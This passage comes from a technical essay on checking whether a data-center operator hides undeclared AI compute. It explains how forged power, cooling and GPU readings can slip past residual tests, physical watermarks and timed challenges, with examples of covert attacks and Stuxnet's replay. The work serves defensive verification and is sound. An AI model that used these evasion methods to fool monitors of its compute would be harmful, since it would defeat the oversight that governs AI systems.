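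However, the alarm doesn't identify which readings are false. A common next step in power grids is to discard the reading with the largest residual and repeat the test. Here, that reading comes from the verifier's meter, the only accurate one. The other two readings match exactly, so the software would accept 60 kilowatts.

More forged channels make this worse. With nine forged readings of 60 and one true reading of 100, the estimate is 64. The true reading's residual is 36, while each forged one has a residual of only −4. A verifier should therefore compare the 100 kilowatts it measured directly with the 60 that the operator reported, instead of averaging its own reading with the other channels.

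Small falsifications can still pass. If the operator hides 6 kilowatts in this example, J is about 6 before any noise, which is at the threshold. A verifier relying on a single set of readings would miss many falsifications of that size.

### How many readings need protection?

Bobba and colleagues showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that, in the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to rule out such forgeries. The set contains as many readings as there are unknowns, which in the 300-bus grid means 299 of the 1,122 meters. These must be chosen so that every unknown can be calculated from their readings alone.

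A verifier often needs only some of the unknowns. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, proved that a set of protected meters secures the chosen unknowns if and only if those meters alone are enough to calculate them. Finding the smallest such set is hard for large grids. Their exact method could take days on the 300-bus grid, but an approximate method took seconds and found a set close to the smallest possible.

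Whether a consistency check catches forged readings depends on which meters the verifier protects. Suppose rack A draws 100 kilowatts and rack B draws 50. Each has its own meter, and a third meter on the shared cable reads 150. If the verifier protects only the third meter, the operator can report 60 for A and 90 for B. These readings pass every check because they still add up to 150. The operator has then attributed 40 kilowatts of hidden work on A to B, where it may have declared permitted work. The verifier can prevent this by also protecting A's meter, since it can then subtract A's power from the total to get B's.

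One protected meter is therefore enough to establish the total power of a hundred racks on one supply, but the verifier would need a hundred protected readings to establish the power of each rack.

For protecting readings in a power grid, Bi and Zhang mention guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication systems, which a power company can install itself. A verifier, however, can't rely on protections that the operator installs, so its protected readings have to come from outside sensors.

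### Readings that change over time

The calculations so far treat each set of readings as a snapshot, but cooling water takes time to warm up. Suppose a rack is running a declared job at 60 kilowatts, and the operator starts a hidden job that uses another 40. The power jumps to 100 kilowatts immediately, but the water's temperature rise takes several minutes to go from 9.6 K to 15.9 K.

The operator wants the reported rise to stay at 9.6 K, so it will eventually have to subtract 6.4 K. If it subtracts the full amount at noon, the reported rise drops to 3.2 K and then climbs back, which wouldn't happen with a steady 60-kilowatt rack. Instead, the operator has to subtract only the warming the hidden job has caused so far. If the cooling loop responds with a time constant of five minutes, for example, that is about 4.0 K after five minutes.

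Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, worked out the general method for systems that a controller steers. This covert attack requires the attacker to sit between the controller and the plant, where it can read and change the traffic in both directions. It then does three things:

1. It adds its own command, v, to the controller's command, u.
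2. It uses a model of the plant to calculate what v will do to the sensor readings over time.
3. It subtracts that effect from the readings before they reach the controller.

If P stands for the plant's response to a command, and the attacker's model is exact, the controller receives:

P(u + v) − Pv = Pu

The forged readings are the ones the controller would have received without the attack, including the genuine noise and disturbances. Calculating them requires a linear plant whose behavior doesn't change over time. Smith adds that the model of the plant can be somewhat wrong, as long as the error is smaller than the uncertainty the controller was designed to handle.

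In Smith's simulation, an attacker took over two irrigation canals and kept the water in the first one 0.1 meters too low. When the controller raised its target from 0.64 to 0.94 meters, its readings showed 0.94 but the water reached only 0.84. The main visible trace was an error of up to 0.03 meters in the second canal's reading during the first ten minutes of the attack. Smith thought ordinary noise and small disturbances would hide it.

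A data center operator has an easier task than this attacker because it can leave its cooling controller alone and forge only the copies of the readings it sends to the verifier. It needs to intercept commands only if the verifier can send them.

Other attacks need different resources. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks by how well the attacker knows the system, which data the attacker can read, and what the attacker can change.

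| Attack | Knowledge of the system | What the attacker must read | What the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: block the data | None | Nothing | Whether data arrive |
| Replay: show recorded readings | None for the replay itself | The channels it will replay | The same channels |
| Bias injection: slowly add a constant error | Limited | Nothing | Some readings or commands |
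| Zero-dynamics: send commands whose effects cancel out at the sensors | Exact model of the plant | Nothing | Commands |
| Covert: change the plant and subtract the effect from the readings | Full | Readings and commands | Readings and commands |

Teixeira and colleagues say the covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, its controller and the anomaly detector. This seems too strict, since Smith's derivation works without any knowledge of the controller.

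One analysis classifies one of Stuxnet's modes of operation as a replay attack combined with physical sabotage. In that analysis, Stuxnet's control of so many readings mattered because an attacker who can replace every relevant reading can use replay without a model of the system. If some sensors remain out of reach, the attacker has to know the system well enough to keep the sabotage from affecting those sensors' readings.

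In a zero-dynamics attack, by contrast, the attacker doesn't have to falsify any sensor readings. A loose equivalent in a data center would be moving a job between two racks on the same power meter, which would correctly show no change in the total.

*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a defense against covert attacks that works, under certain conditions, if one channel for commands and two for readings are secure. In a data center, the verifier would therefore need both outside sensors and a secure way to send commands.

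### Imperfect models and nonlinear physics

Real forgers don't know H exactly, and their mistakes add an error to the residual that grows with the size of the falsification. But the test has to allow for ordinary meter noise, so small mistakes also pass. Suppose the operator's heat model is off by 5%, so the operator subtracts 40 kilowatts from the power reading but only 38 from the heat reading. The readings are then 60 and 62, which gives a J of 0.5, well below the threshold of 3.84.

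The verifier's model is also imperfect, and probably worse than the operator's. For example, if the verifier can estimate the heat the fans remove only to within 10 kilowatts, it has to accept mismatches of about that size between the power and water readings.

A forger can also learn the model from old readings. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026), which tests a way to detect small forgeries, assumes an attacker with abundant historical data and calls this a worst case. The forgeries should be less convincing if the attacker has fewer records or controls only some of the meters, or if the system has changed since the records were made. An intruder might well face these limits, but an operator has years of its own records and can keep collecting more, so a verifier guarding against forgery by the operator normally faces the worst case.

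Forged readings can also pass the checks when the physics is nonlinear, although the proof by Liu, Ning and Reiter relies on a linear model. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, and so is the equation for the rack's heat if both the flow and the temperature rise can change, because it multiplies the two. A forger who knows the equations can pick a false state and calculate what every meter would show in it. The operator in the rack example did this when it reported a lower flow.

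*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes all the combinations of readings that the physics allows as a curved surface. The residual measures how far a set of readings is from that surface. A forger who changes the readings but keeps them on the surface therefore leaves no unusual residual, whatever the surface's shape.

They also showed that an attacker could learn the surface without knowing the grid's layout or the properties of its lines. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. The attacker compresses genuine readings, changes the compressed numbers and uses the network to turn them into a set of false readings.

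An ordinary autoencoder isn't reliable enough for this because it can produce impossible readings. Suppose the only valid readings are squares of real numbers, such as 4 or 9. A network could compress each reading to its cube root and cube the result to recover it, which works for every valid reading. But if an attacker lowers the compressed number below zero, the network outputs a negative number, which can't be the square of a real number. Xiao and Weng avoided such errors by building the general form of the power equations into the network, so it had to learn only the details of each grid.

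The method was tested on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. At the standard size of forgery, 95.1% of the false readings passed the classical residual test, which was set to pass 95% of genuine ones. At triple that size, 92.4% passed. A learned detector did no better, passing 96.9% at the standard size and 94.6% at triple the size. Detection was easier when the attacker had less historical data, and much easier when the attacker controlled fewer than a certain number of meters.

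### Noise that is hard to imitate

The rack forgery described at the start would look suspicious if the operator reported 60.0 kilowatts from both meters every second. Two meters with typical errors of 2 kilowatts each should rarely agree exactly.

The classical test raises an alarm only when J is too large. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, added an alarm for when J is too small. They tested it on three attacks in which a neural network replaces the genuine readings with invented ones. Such networks learn to minimize the squared error, so they tend to produce the average reading for a given situation, without the noise. For rolls of a fair die, for example, the prediction that minimizes squared error is always 3.5, so a record of these predictions would lack the variation of real rolls.

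In the 118-bus grid, the median J was 355 for genuine readings but only 8 to 16 for the forgeries. The classical test caught at most 5% of the forgeries on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, about the same as its false alarm rate. The two-sided test caught 89% to 99%, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine readings. When the researchers changed the shape of the noise or correlated the errors of different meters, detection of one of the attacks fell to between 70% and 88%.

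A forger could try to stop training its network at the point where J looked normal, but this didn't work well because J varied too much from one forgery to the next. Three standard programs for finding unusual data caught at most 6% of the forgeries, because these looked more normal than the genuine readings.

These results mean that the pass rates Xiao and Weng reported may overstate how often forgeries would get past a defender, because they counted a forgery as successful if its residual was small enough and didn't check whether it was too small.

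But a forger can avoid the problem by altering genuine readings instead of inventing new ones. If the true readings are 101.2 and 98.9 kilowatts, the operator can subtract 40 from each and report 61.2 and 58.9. This preserves the noise and leaves J unchanged, so the two-sided test can't detect the change. If the hidden job's power varies, the operator can subtract the actual power use of the GPUs running it at each moment. Liu, Wu and Liu didn't test this kind of forgery, and they explicitly excluded attackers who adapt to their test.

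### Detectors that learn what is normal

Another approach is to train a program on a long history of readings to pick up patterns that the physical model leaves out. This could catch an operator that reports a plausible power level but an implausible daily pattern. It is unclear whether such a detector still works when the forger knows about it.

Recent studies suggest that physical consistency checks often fail to catch forged readings. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that learns from historical data how a grid's readings affect one another, then alters only the channels the attacker controls. In tests that included ten machine-learning detectors, it scored 18.69% on a measure that combines stealth with damage to the estimate of the grid's state, while the best competing attack scored 5.61%. These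 scores are not the share of attacks that escaped detection, but the comparison shows that forgery methods are still improving.

The most useful test for a verifier comes from research on pedestrian traffic. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) used six years of data from Melbourne's street pedestrian counters. Their detector combines a learned model with a conservation law, which holds that people who walk into a junction must also leave it, apart from those who enter or leave at places such as shops and stations. They then gave a simulated attacker full access to the detector so it could search for the most damaging forgery that wouldn't set off the alarm.

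The conservation law reduced the worst error that an attacker could cause by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when it controlled a third of them. The law helps because a forged count has to fit the true counts around it, and fewer true counts remain as the attacker takes over more counters. The operator of a data center would usually control far more than a third of the channels, and might control all of them except the verifier's own.

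## Can a secret signal expose replayed sensor data?

A forger who replays a recording doesn't need a physical model, but the recording can't reflect anything that happens after it was made. Someone can therefore make small, unpredictable changes to the equipment and check whether the readings change to match.

Bruno Sinopoli, an engineer then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his student Yilin Mo worked out the mathematics of this idea in 2009. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the notice for a talk about the work, compares a replay attack to intruders recording a security video and playing it back during the break-in.

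### Why an ordinary detector accepts a recording

Mo and Sinopoli studied plants that a controller steers automatically, such as a cooling loop whose pump speed depends on the water temperature. Liu, Mo and Johansson's survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack* describes such a plant with two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here k counts time steps. The state x contains the quantities that matter, such as temperatures, u contains the controller's commands, and y contains the sensor readings. Random disturbances to the plant are w, and sensor noise is v. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes how commands change the state, and C describes how the state appears in the readings.

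The controller cannot measure the state x directly, so it uses a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of x. At each step, the filter predicts the next reading from its current estimate and the latest command. When the reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate partway toward that reading. A table K determines how far the estimate moves, and it moves less when the sensors are noisier. The controller then multiplies the estimate by another table, L, to get its next command.

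The residual is now the difference between each reading and the filter's prediction. A chi-squared detector scores the residuals much as a power grid's control center does, but adds up the scores over the last T steps. With m sensors, the total averages mT when nothing is wrong.

Suppose an attacker records the readings while the plant is running steadily, then plays them back while sending harmful commands. At first the filter's estimate differs from the one it had when the recording began. Each step multiplies this gap by the table M = (A + BL)(I − KC), where I is the table that leaves values unchanged. If M is a single number, say 0.5, the gap shrinks to less than a thousandth in ten steps. The filter then makes almost the same predictions as it did during the recording, so the residuals almost repeat too, and the detector raises alarms only about as often as it does on genuine data.

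If M makes the gap grow instead, the detector will eventually catch the replay without a secret signal. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for plants that change continuously instead of in steps. But a plant's owner can't count on such an M, because engineers choose K and L to control the plant well, and a good choice may well make the gap shrink.

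### How the signal raises the score

Mo and Sinopoli's solution was to add a small random number, Δu, to each command. The filter knows the number and includes its effect in the prediction. A live plant responds to it, so the residuals stay normal. A recording doesn't, and the average score over T steps rises:

live: mT

replayed: mT + 2T · tr(CᵀΣ⁻¹CU), where U = MUMᵀ + BQBᵀ

Q is the variance of the secret signal, Σ is the normal variance of the residuals, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. U measures the accumulated effect of the signal's past values on the filter's estimate. The filter's prediction includes the effect of the current signal, which the recording lacks, and the recording includes the effect of an old signal, which the prediction lacks. These two mismatches are the same size on average, which gives the factor of 2.

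With one sensor, suppose B, C and Σ are all 1, M is 0.5, and the signal's variance is 0.3. Then U is 0.3 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4, and a replay adds 0.8 to the average score at each step. Over 100 steps, live readings score about 100 and replayed ones about 180. A threshold of 124 would cause false alarms about 5% of the time.

The price is worse control, since the controller had already chosen the best command it could and the signal pushes the plant away from it. The added cost per step is:

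tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

V is the penalty for using the actuators, the valves and motors that carry out commands, and S is the penalty for leaving the plant away from its target. The rise in the score and the added penalty are both proportional to Q. Doubling the size of the signal quadruples Q, and so quadruples both.

An engineer can do better by choosing which commands to vary. In a comparison that Sinopoli (2021) presented in *Toward AI-enhanced Design of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, the best choice made the score rise roughly ten times as much. Even so, a single check may miss a replay. When he simulated signals of different strengths, the detection rates at each time step stayed below 40%.

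Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, gave the method its usual name, physical watermarking. They also let each random number depend on the ones before it. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, the best such signal is a noisy oscillation at one frequency, chosen so that the plant's response is easy to detect relative to how much the signal worsens control. But the signal becomes easier to predict as each value depends more on earlier ones, so the designer has to limit that dependence.

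Running the signal only some of the time would also reduce the disturbance it causes to the plant. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) lists this approach among earlier proposals. But a forger who learned the schedule could replay data in the gaps.

### A two-kilowatt pattern

A verifier at a data center could apply the same idea without a Kalman filter. Suppose it installs a load bank, a box of resistors that turns electricity into heat, on a circuit whose power readings normally have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts. At each step, it randomly sets the load bank's power 2 kilowatts above or below a fixed level. This raises the standard deviation of the total only slightly, to about 10.2 kilowatts.

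The verifier then takes each reading's difference from the average, reverses its sign if the pattern was negative at that moment, and averages the results. If the readings are live, the result is about 2 kilowatts, because the rest of the variation mostly cancels out. If they come from a recording, the current pattern is missing and the expected result is 0, even if the recording contains an older pattern, since the two patterns are unrelated.

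With 400 independent readings, the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5 kilowatts, so the expected results for live and replayed data are four standard errors apart. If the verifier rejects anything below 1 kilowatt, it will wrongly reject live data about 2.3% of the time and wrongly accept replayed data equally often. With 1,600 readings, both error rates fall to about 3 in 100,000. Halving the pattern to 1 kilowatt would require four times as many readings for the same accuracy.

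The readings have to be independent, which may make the test slow. If the load drifts so slowly that only one reading a minute adds new information, 400 readings take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A temperature test would take even longer, because water in a cooling loop with a time constant of five minutes shows only 18% of a change in heat after one minute and 86% after ten. Holding each value for ten minutes would take almost three days for 400 values.

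A bigger problem is that the test doesn't show whether the readings are complete. If the operator hides a job by subtracting 40 kilowatts from every live reading, the 2-kilowatt pattern remains and the result is still 2. If the operator instead multiplies every reading by 0.6, the result drops to 1.2, which a long enough test could distinguish from 2.

### What dynamic watermarking guarantees

Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the theory from replays to any false data that sensors might report, even if every sensor is malicious and they all collude. They begin with one sensor and one actuator:

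x[t+1] = ax[t] + bu[t] + w[t+1]

Without a secret signal, an attacker who controls the sensor and knows the plant and the controller's rule can compute every command, because the commands depend only on the readings the sensor has reported. The attacker can then simulate the plant with invented noise and report the simulated readings. Nothing in those readings would reveal that they were not real measurements.

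The defense is for the actuator to add its own secret random numbers, Δu, to the commands. Let z be the reported reading and u* the command before the addition. The part of the report that the public information can't explain is:

q = z[t+1] − az[t] − bu*[t]

If the sensor reports its true measurements, q is the plant's own noise plus the signal's effect, bΔu. The actuator makes two checks. The average square of q − bΔu should equal the variance of the noise, and the average square of q itself should equal the variance of the noise plus the variance of bΔu.

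The table shows why it needs both, for a case in which each variance is 1.

| What the sensor reports | Signal subtracted (should be 1) | Signal left in (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1 | 2 |
| The model's prediction, with no noise | 1 | 0 |
| A simulation with invented noise of variance 2 | 3 | 2 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that a sensor can pass both checks indefinitely only if the average power of its distortion is zero. For a stable plant, this means the average squared difference between the reported and true values is also zero. They extended the main result to plants with many sensors and actuators.

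The guarantee concerns a long-run average, so a sensor that gave false readings for a day and accurate ones forever after would satisfy it. A real test has to use a limited number of readings and accept some false alarms and delay. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the plant's equations and that the actuators carry out their commands faithfully. A hidden job in a data center breaks the second assumption because it is an extra input missing from the verifier's equation. An operator that subtracts the job's effect from live readings reports exactly what the equation predicts.

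### Two ways around the signal

The first way to defeat the test is to read the signal and calculate the response. In the load-bank example, an operator that knows the pattern can take yesterday's readings and add or subtract 2 kilowatts at the right moments. The verifier's test then gives 2, as it would for live data.

Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, showed that an attacker can fake the plant's response to the secret signal without knowing the plant in advance. The attacker intercepts the commands and the readings. An adaptive filter, which adjusts its own settings to reduce its errors, learns how the readings respond to the commands and separates the secret signal from the ordinary commands. The attacker then calculates the response to the secret signal and adds it to old readings. The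 researchers proved that the chi-squared detector can't catch an attacker who recovers the signal exactly, and they demonstrated the attack on a simulated chemical plant with four inputs and four outputs.

They also proposed using several watermarks, which detected this attacker in their simulations. This approach should help most against an intruder who needs time to learn how the plant responds, but a data center's operator may know the response before the verifier arrives.

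Sinopoli draws the stricter conclusion that the defender must hide all the plant's inputs, because an attacker who sees them can simulate the output. A computer generates the random signal from a number called the seed, which he calls the root of trust. If the operator's controller produces the signal or carries it to the load bank, the operator can read it. The verifier therefore has to generate the signal on its own device, apply it through its own equipment, and check the result on its own computer.

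Even then, the operator can look for the signal in the electricity. If it measures only the total power, it can guess the pattern's direction correctly from a single reading only about 58% of the time, because the 2-kilowatt pattern is much smaller than the normal variation of 10 kilowatts. But if the operator clamps a meter around the load bank's own cable, it sees the pattern almost immediately. The verifier could demand readings within a second, but a computer can add 2 kilowatts to a reading much faster than that. A deadline helps only if it is shorter than the time the operator needs to detect the change and forge a response.

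The second way around the secret signal is the covert attack that Smith described, which doesn't require reading the signal. The attacker sends its own commands and subtracts their effect from the live readings. The plant's response to the secret signal remains in those readings unchanged, so the defender sees the response it expects. Sinopoli lists this as a separate challenge for watermarking.

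One answer is a moving target defense, which secretly changes the plant's behavior so that the attacker's model is soon out of date. The owner of a chemical plant might be able to hide these changes from an intruder, but a verifier would struggle to hide them from a data center operator who can inspect all the equipment and measure every change.

Another method, the multiplicative watermark, acts on the readings instead of the commands. A device at the sensor scrambles each reading with a secret filter, and the receiver reverses the process. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, this doesn't affect control when there is no attack. The filter's settings have to change, because a recording made with the current settings would still unscramble correctly. The method also needs a device at the sensor that the forger can't control, and a verifier with such a device could have it sign the readings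 instead.

### Tests on a water system

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) tests a watermark on WADI, a scaled-down water network with real pipes, pumps and valves. In the test scenario, a thief takes water from a pipe and replays normal readings to hide the leak. An ordinary residual detector had missed the theft when the thief replayed all the sensor and valve data the detector used.

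For the watermark, the researchers randomly varied the valves feeding six consumer tanks between 25% and 45% open, a range that still supplied enough water on average. A statistical test then compared the distribution of the flow residuals with the distribution they expected under a replay. The table gives the share of replays that the test detected.

| Readings in each test | Five of the tanks | The sixth tank |
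|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

As the sixth tank shows, a watermark can work much better on one tank than on another with the same kind of valve and flow meter. A verifier would therefore need to test each circuit separately rather than rely on the average result for a site.

The equipment also imposed limits on the signal that the equations leave out. When a valve was less than 20% open, the change in flow was too small to distinguish from normal operation. Above 45%, the flow was already near its maximum. Each setting had to last long enough for the flow to settle, and the tanks filled so quickly that an experiment could last only 120 minutes. Valve changes across this range were far from subtle, and the researchers had to override the normal controllers to make them.

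Ahmed and colleagues tested the system over a few weeks, but not against an attacker who records watermarked data and replays it. They argue that such an attacker would need time to learn each new pattern and might be exposed in the meantime. Their argument is plausible for a thief outside the control system but less so for an operator that can measure the pattern directly.

Recent research has mostly tried to make watermarks less burdensome or suitable for more kinds of equipment. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to adjust watermarks in machine tool controllers. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) builds a replay detector into a broader theory of faults and attacks. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) deals with replays in nonlinear systems,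 which could matter for data centers because their cooling is nonlinear. These advances would help a verifier use a weaker signal or a better model, but the verifier would still need to keep the signal hidden from the operator.

### Would a watermark have caught Stuxnet?

Stuxnet's 21-second loop of old pressure readings would probably have been exposed if the protection system at Natanz had used a watermark, making small random changes to a valve and checking the pressure after each one. During the attack, Stuxnet blocked the system's commands to the valves and fed it the old readings. Those readings would have reflected earlier changes instead of the latest one. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that Stuxnet could calculate the pressures that the latest change should have produced.

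A check inside the S7-417 might have detected the replay, since the plant's program kept running on that controller. However, Stuxnet could have blocked the warning, which would have had to leave through the same controller. Running both the check and the alarm on a separate computer would have been safer.

The valves were also poorly suited to a watermark. Many of them isolated a centrifuge or released gas, so opening or closing them at random could have disturbed the cascade. Ahmed and colleagues note that watermarks don't work well on equipment that only switches on and off. Small changes to the rotor speed might have worked better, if the centrifuges could tolerate them, because a frozen speed reading would not have reflected a change of even one hertz. But if the S7-315 had generated the changes, Stuxnet would have stopped them when it suspended the plant's program.

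Attackers who found a watermark while studying the plant could also have adapted to it. Stuxnet already had access to the commands, so a later version could have calculated the expected response and added it to the recording. Dynamic watermarking would have offered no guarantee, because it assumes honest actuators and Stuxnet controlled the valves and motors. To catch an adapted version, the plant would have needed to send the secret signal to a motor or valve by a route that bypassed the infected controller, and to measure the response with a sensor whose readings the controller couldn't alter.

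## Can random challenges expose false data-center readings?

A watermark is small enough to disappear into ordinary noise, so a verifier may need hundreds of readings to find it. In a challenge, which is an occasional test, the verifier asks for something specific at an unpredictable moment, knowing what a correct answer looks like and how soon it should arrive. A single challenge can reveal more than a long stretch of watermarked data, but the operator learns immediately that a test is under way. The test is useful only if the operator can't produce the right answer in time without doing what the verifier asked.

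### Switching off the probe

Some sensors, such as radar and certain wheel-speed sensors in cars, send out energy and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a method first published in 2015 for protecting such sensors from someone nearby who transmits a false signal. At random moments, the sensor stops transmitting for a few milliseconds. The received signal should then vanish, because there is nothing to reflect. Any signal that remains must come from another transmitter.

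An attacker who knows about the test can stop transmitting too, but only after noticing the silence, and the attacker's hardware also takes time to stop. In one example, the false signal took 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal took about 15 times as long, which could have masked the false one. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's own signal will fade, and subtracts that prediction from the measurement. In the example, this made the false signal visible.

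The researchers tested PyCRA on a toothed ring from a Mazda wheel, with a second magnetic coil as the attacker. In more than 30 experiments, a sensor taking 10,000 readings a second reliably detected an attacker who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 readings a second, it could detect a delay of 100 to 200 microseconds. Coils powerful enough for the attack take well over 200 microseconds to stop, according to the researchers' survey of commercial parts.

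PyCRA can also make the end of the silence harder to notice by restarting the signal at reduced strength. Shoukry and colleagues proved that when the signal is at a third of its normal strength, an attacker needs nine times as long to detect it with the same reliability. An attacker who restarts their own signal too early is exposed. If this happens in 1% of challenges, the chance of exposure within 100 challenges is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

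But some attackers can react faster than a coil allows. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) built PyCRA into a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an infusion, and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. KAIST's *Sampling Race*, a summary from their university, gives the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds. A sensor that takes 200,000 readings a second has 5 microseconds between readings, so the attacker could stop its false signal before the next reading. Faster sampling would help only until somebody built a faster attacker.

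PyCRA also assumes that the attacker can't touch the sensor or its software, and that the object being measured can be trusted. Neither assumption holds when the attacker is the data center's operator. The operator can change the reading after the sensor takes it, so it doesn't have to stop a physical signal. A deadline is useful against the operator only if answering requires a task that takes its hardware a noticeable time.

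### A block of data in GPU memory

Moving large amounts of data into a GPU takes a noticeable time. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use this to test whether a GPU's memory is free of undeclared work:

1. The challenger has 60 gigabytes of random data, which can't be compressed, loaded into the GPU's memory.
2. It waits for a random time of up to 120 seconds.
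3. It sends the GPU a set of new random numbers.
4. The GPU runs many copies of Argon2id, a calculation designed to need a lot of memory, which mixes the random numbers with data from the block.
5. The GPU combines the results into one short hash and returns it.
6. The challenger checks both the hash and the time it took to arrive.

The random numbers stop the operator from preparing the answer in advance. Argon2id also reads memory in an order that depends on its earlier results, so the GPU can't easily fetch the right data ahead of time.

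Suppose the operator has moved part of the block to the host's memory to make room for a hidden model. The GPU must then fetch that part over its connection to the host, which is much slower than reading from its own memory. The added delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection, so fetching 20 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes a second would add about 0.4 seconds.

In 550 measurements on an NVIDIA H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's. The researchers then ran language models on the same GPU. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit in the GPU's memory, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers were visibly late. Smaller models caused less delay. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hidden job that needed less than about 20 gigabytes could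 run without displacing the block.

During ten minutes of continuous language-model work, the challenges had a negligible effect on power use and on how fast the models produced text. The main drawback is that permitted work can't use the 60 gigabytes.

Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of puzzle that keep the GPU computing continuously: searching for a hash below a target value, multiplying large matrices, and performing a long chain of calculations that must happen in order. Other work on the GPU slows the answers down. But these puzzles used more power, and the hash search and the chain noticeably slowed the permitted work.

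### What a late answer means

A late answer to the memory challenge suggests that some of the block was outside the GPU's memory, but it doesn't show why. The operator may have been running a hidden model, or a permitted one may have grown too large. Network congestion could also delay an answer, though 350 milliseconds is long for traffic within one building.

One late answer to the hash puzzle is weak evidence. The GPU guesses until it succeeds, so its solving times follow an exponential distribution, and an honest GPU will take more than three times the average about 5% of the time. The challenger therefore has to average many answers, and even with 100 of them the standard error is 10% of the mean.

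Monfared and colleagues didn't set a formal time limit or measure how often their memory challenge would raise a false alarm. With random waits of up to 120 seconds, each GPU would receive a challenge about once a minute, so 10,000 GPUs would receive 14.4 million a day. Even if one honest answer in 100,000 were late, the verifier would get 144 false alarms a day. The verifier could reduce these with a method from *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which uses timed challenges to detect malware. It would first measure how long honest answers take, then respond to a doubtful answer with further challenges or a longer calculation.

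An answer that arrives on time shows that some device had fast access to the block, but that device might not be the GPU the verifier meant to test. To prevent a different model of GPU from answering, Monfared and colleagues propose mixing in the small rounding errors characteristic of each model. They accept that an identical GPU could still answer. This loophole may matter less than it seems, because a spare H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte block. If every declared GPU holds a different block, the operator needs one spare for each GPU it wants to free, and it could have run the hidden work on those spares instead. This challenge can't find undeclared GPUs, so the verifier would need another way to do that.

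Monfared and colleagues consider four levels of trust:

- neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy;
- the host has a protected area for running the test, but the GPU is untrusted;
- both use the manufacturer's confidential-computing features;
- the host is trustworthy, but the GPU is not.

A verifier facing a dishonest operator should assume that the GPU's own report of how long the calculation took may be false, and should time the whole exchange on its own clock. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use and say the measurements don't prove that a computation ran correctly.

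*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) objects that such challenges "run their probes on the operator's own untrusted hardware". This is a serious weakness, but more so for the sensor readings than for the hash. An operator that controls all the software still needs the memory available somewhere to produce the right hash on time, whereas it can simply make up a power reading. A correct hash therefore gives the verifier no reason to believe the power or temperature readings that arrive with it.

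### Ordering a change of load

The verifier could test those readings by ordering work that should affect several of them. Suppose a rack is using 60 kilowatts on a declared job. At a random moment, the verifier orders a ten-minute test job that uses 40 more kilowatts and sends 20 gigabytes a second to another rack.

Power and traffic should rise almost immediately, while the cooling water responds slowly. With the same flow as in the earlier rack example, and a time constant of five minutes, the water's temperature rise after t minutes should be:

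9.6 + 6.4 × (1 − e^(−t/5)) kelvin

| Time after the job starts | Power | Added traffic | Temperature rise of the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 60 kW | 0 | 9.6 K |
| 10 seconds | 100 kW | 20 GB/s | 9.8 K |
| 1 minute | 100 kW | 20 GB/s | 10.8 K |
| 5 minutes | 100 kW | 20 GB/s | 13.6 K |
| 10 minutes | 100 kW | 20 GB/s | 15.1 K |

The delays make the test harder to pass with old data. An operator that pastes a recorded rise in power into today's readings also needs a matching rise in traffic and the right temperature curve, all starting at the right moment. If the verifier chooses among 60 starting minutes and eight sizes of job, a recording made beforehand will match by luck about once in 480 tries. Two independent challenges reduce that to about once in 230,000.

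A ten-minute challenge each day would take up only 0.7% of a rack's time, although it might interrupt a training run that spans many racks.

### A recording fails, but a simulation passes

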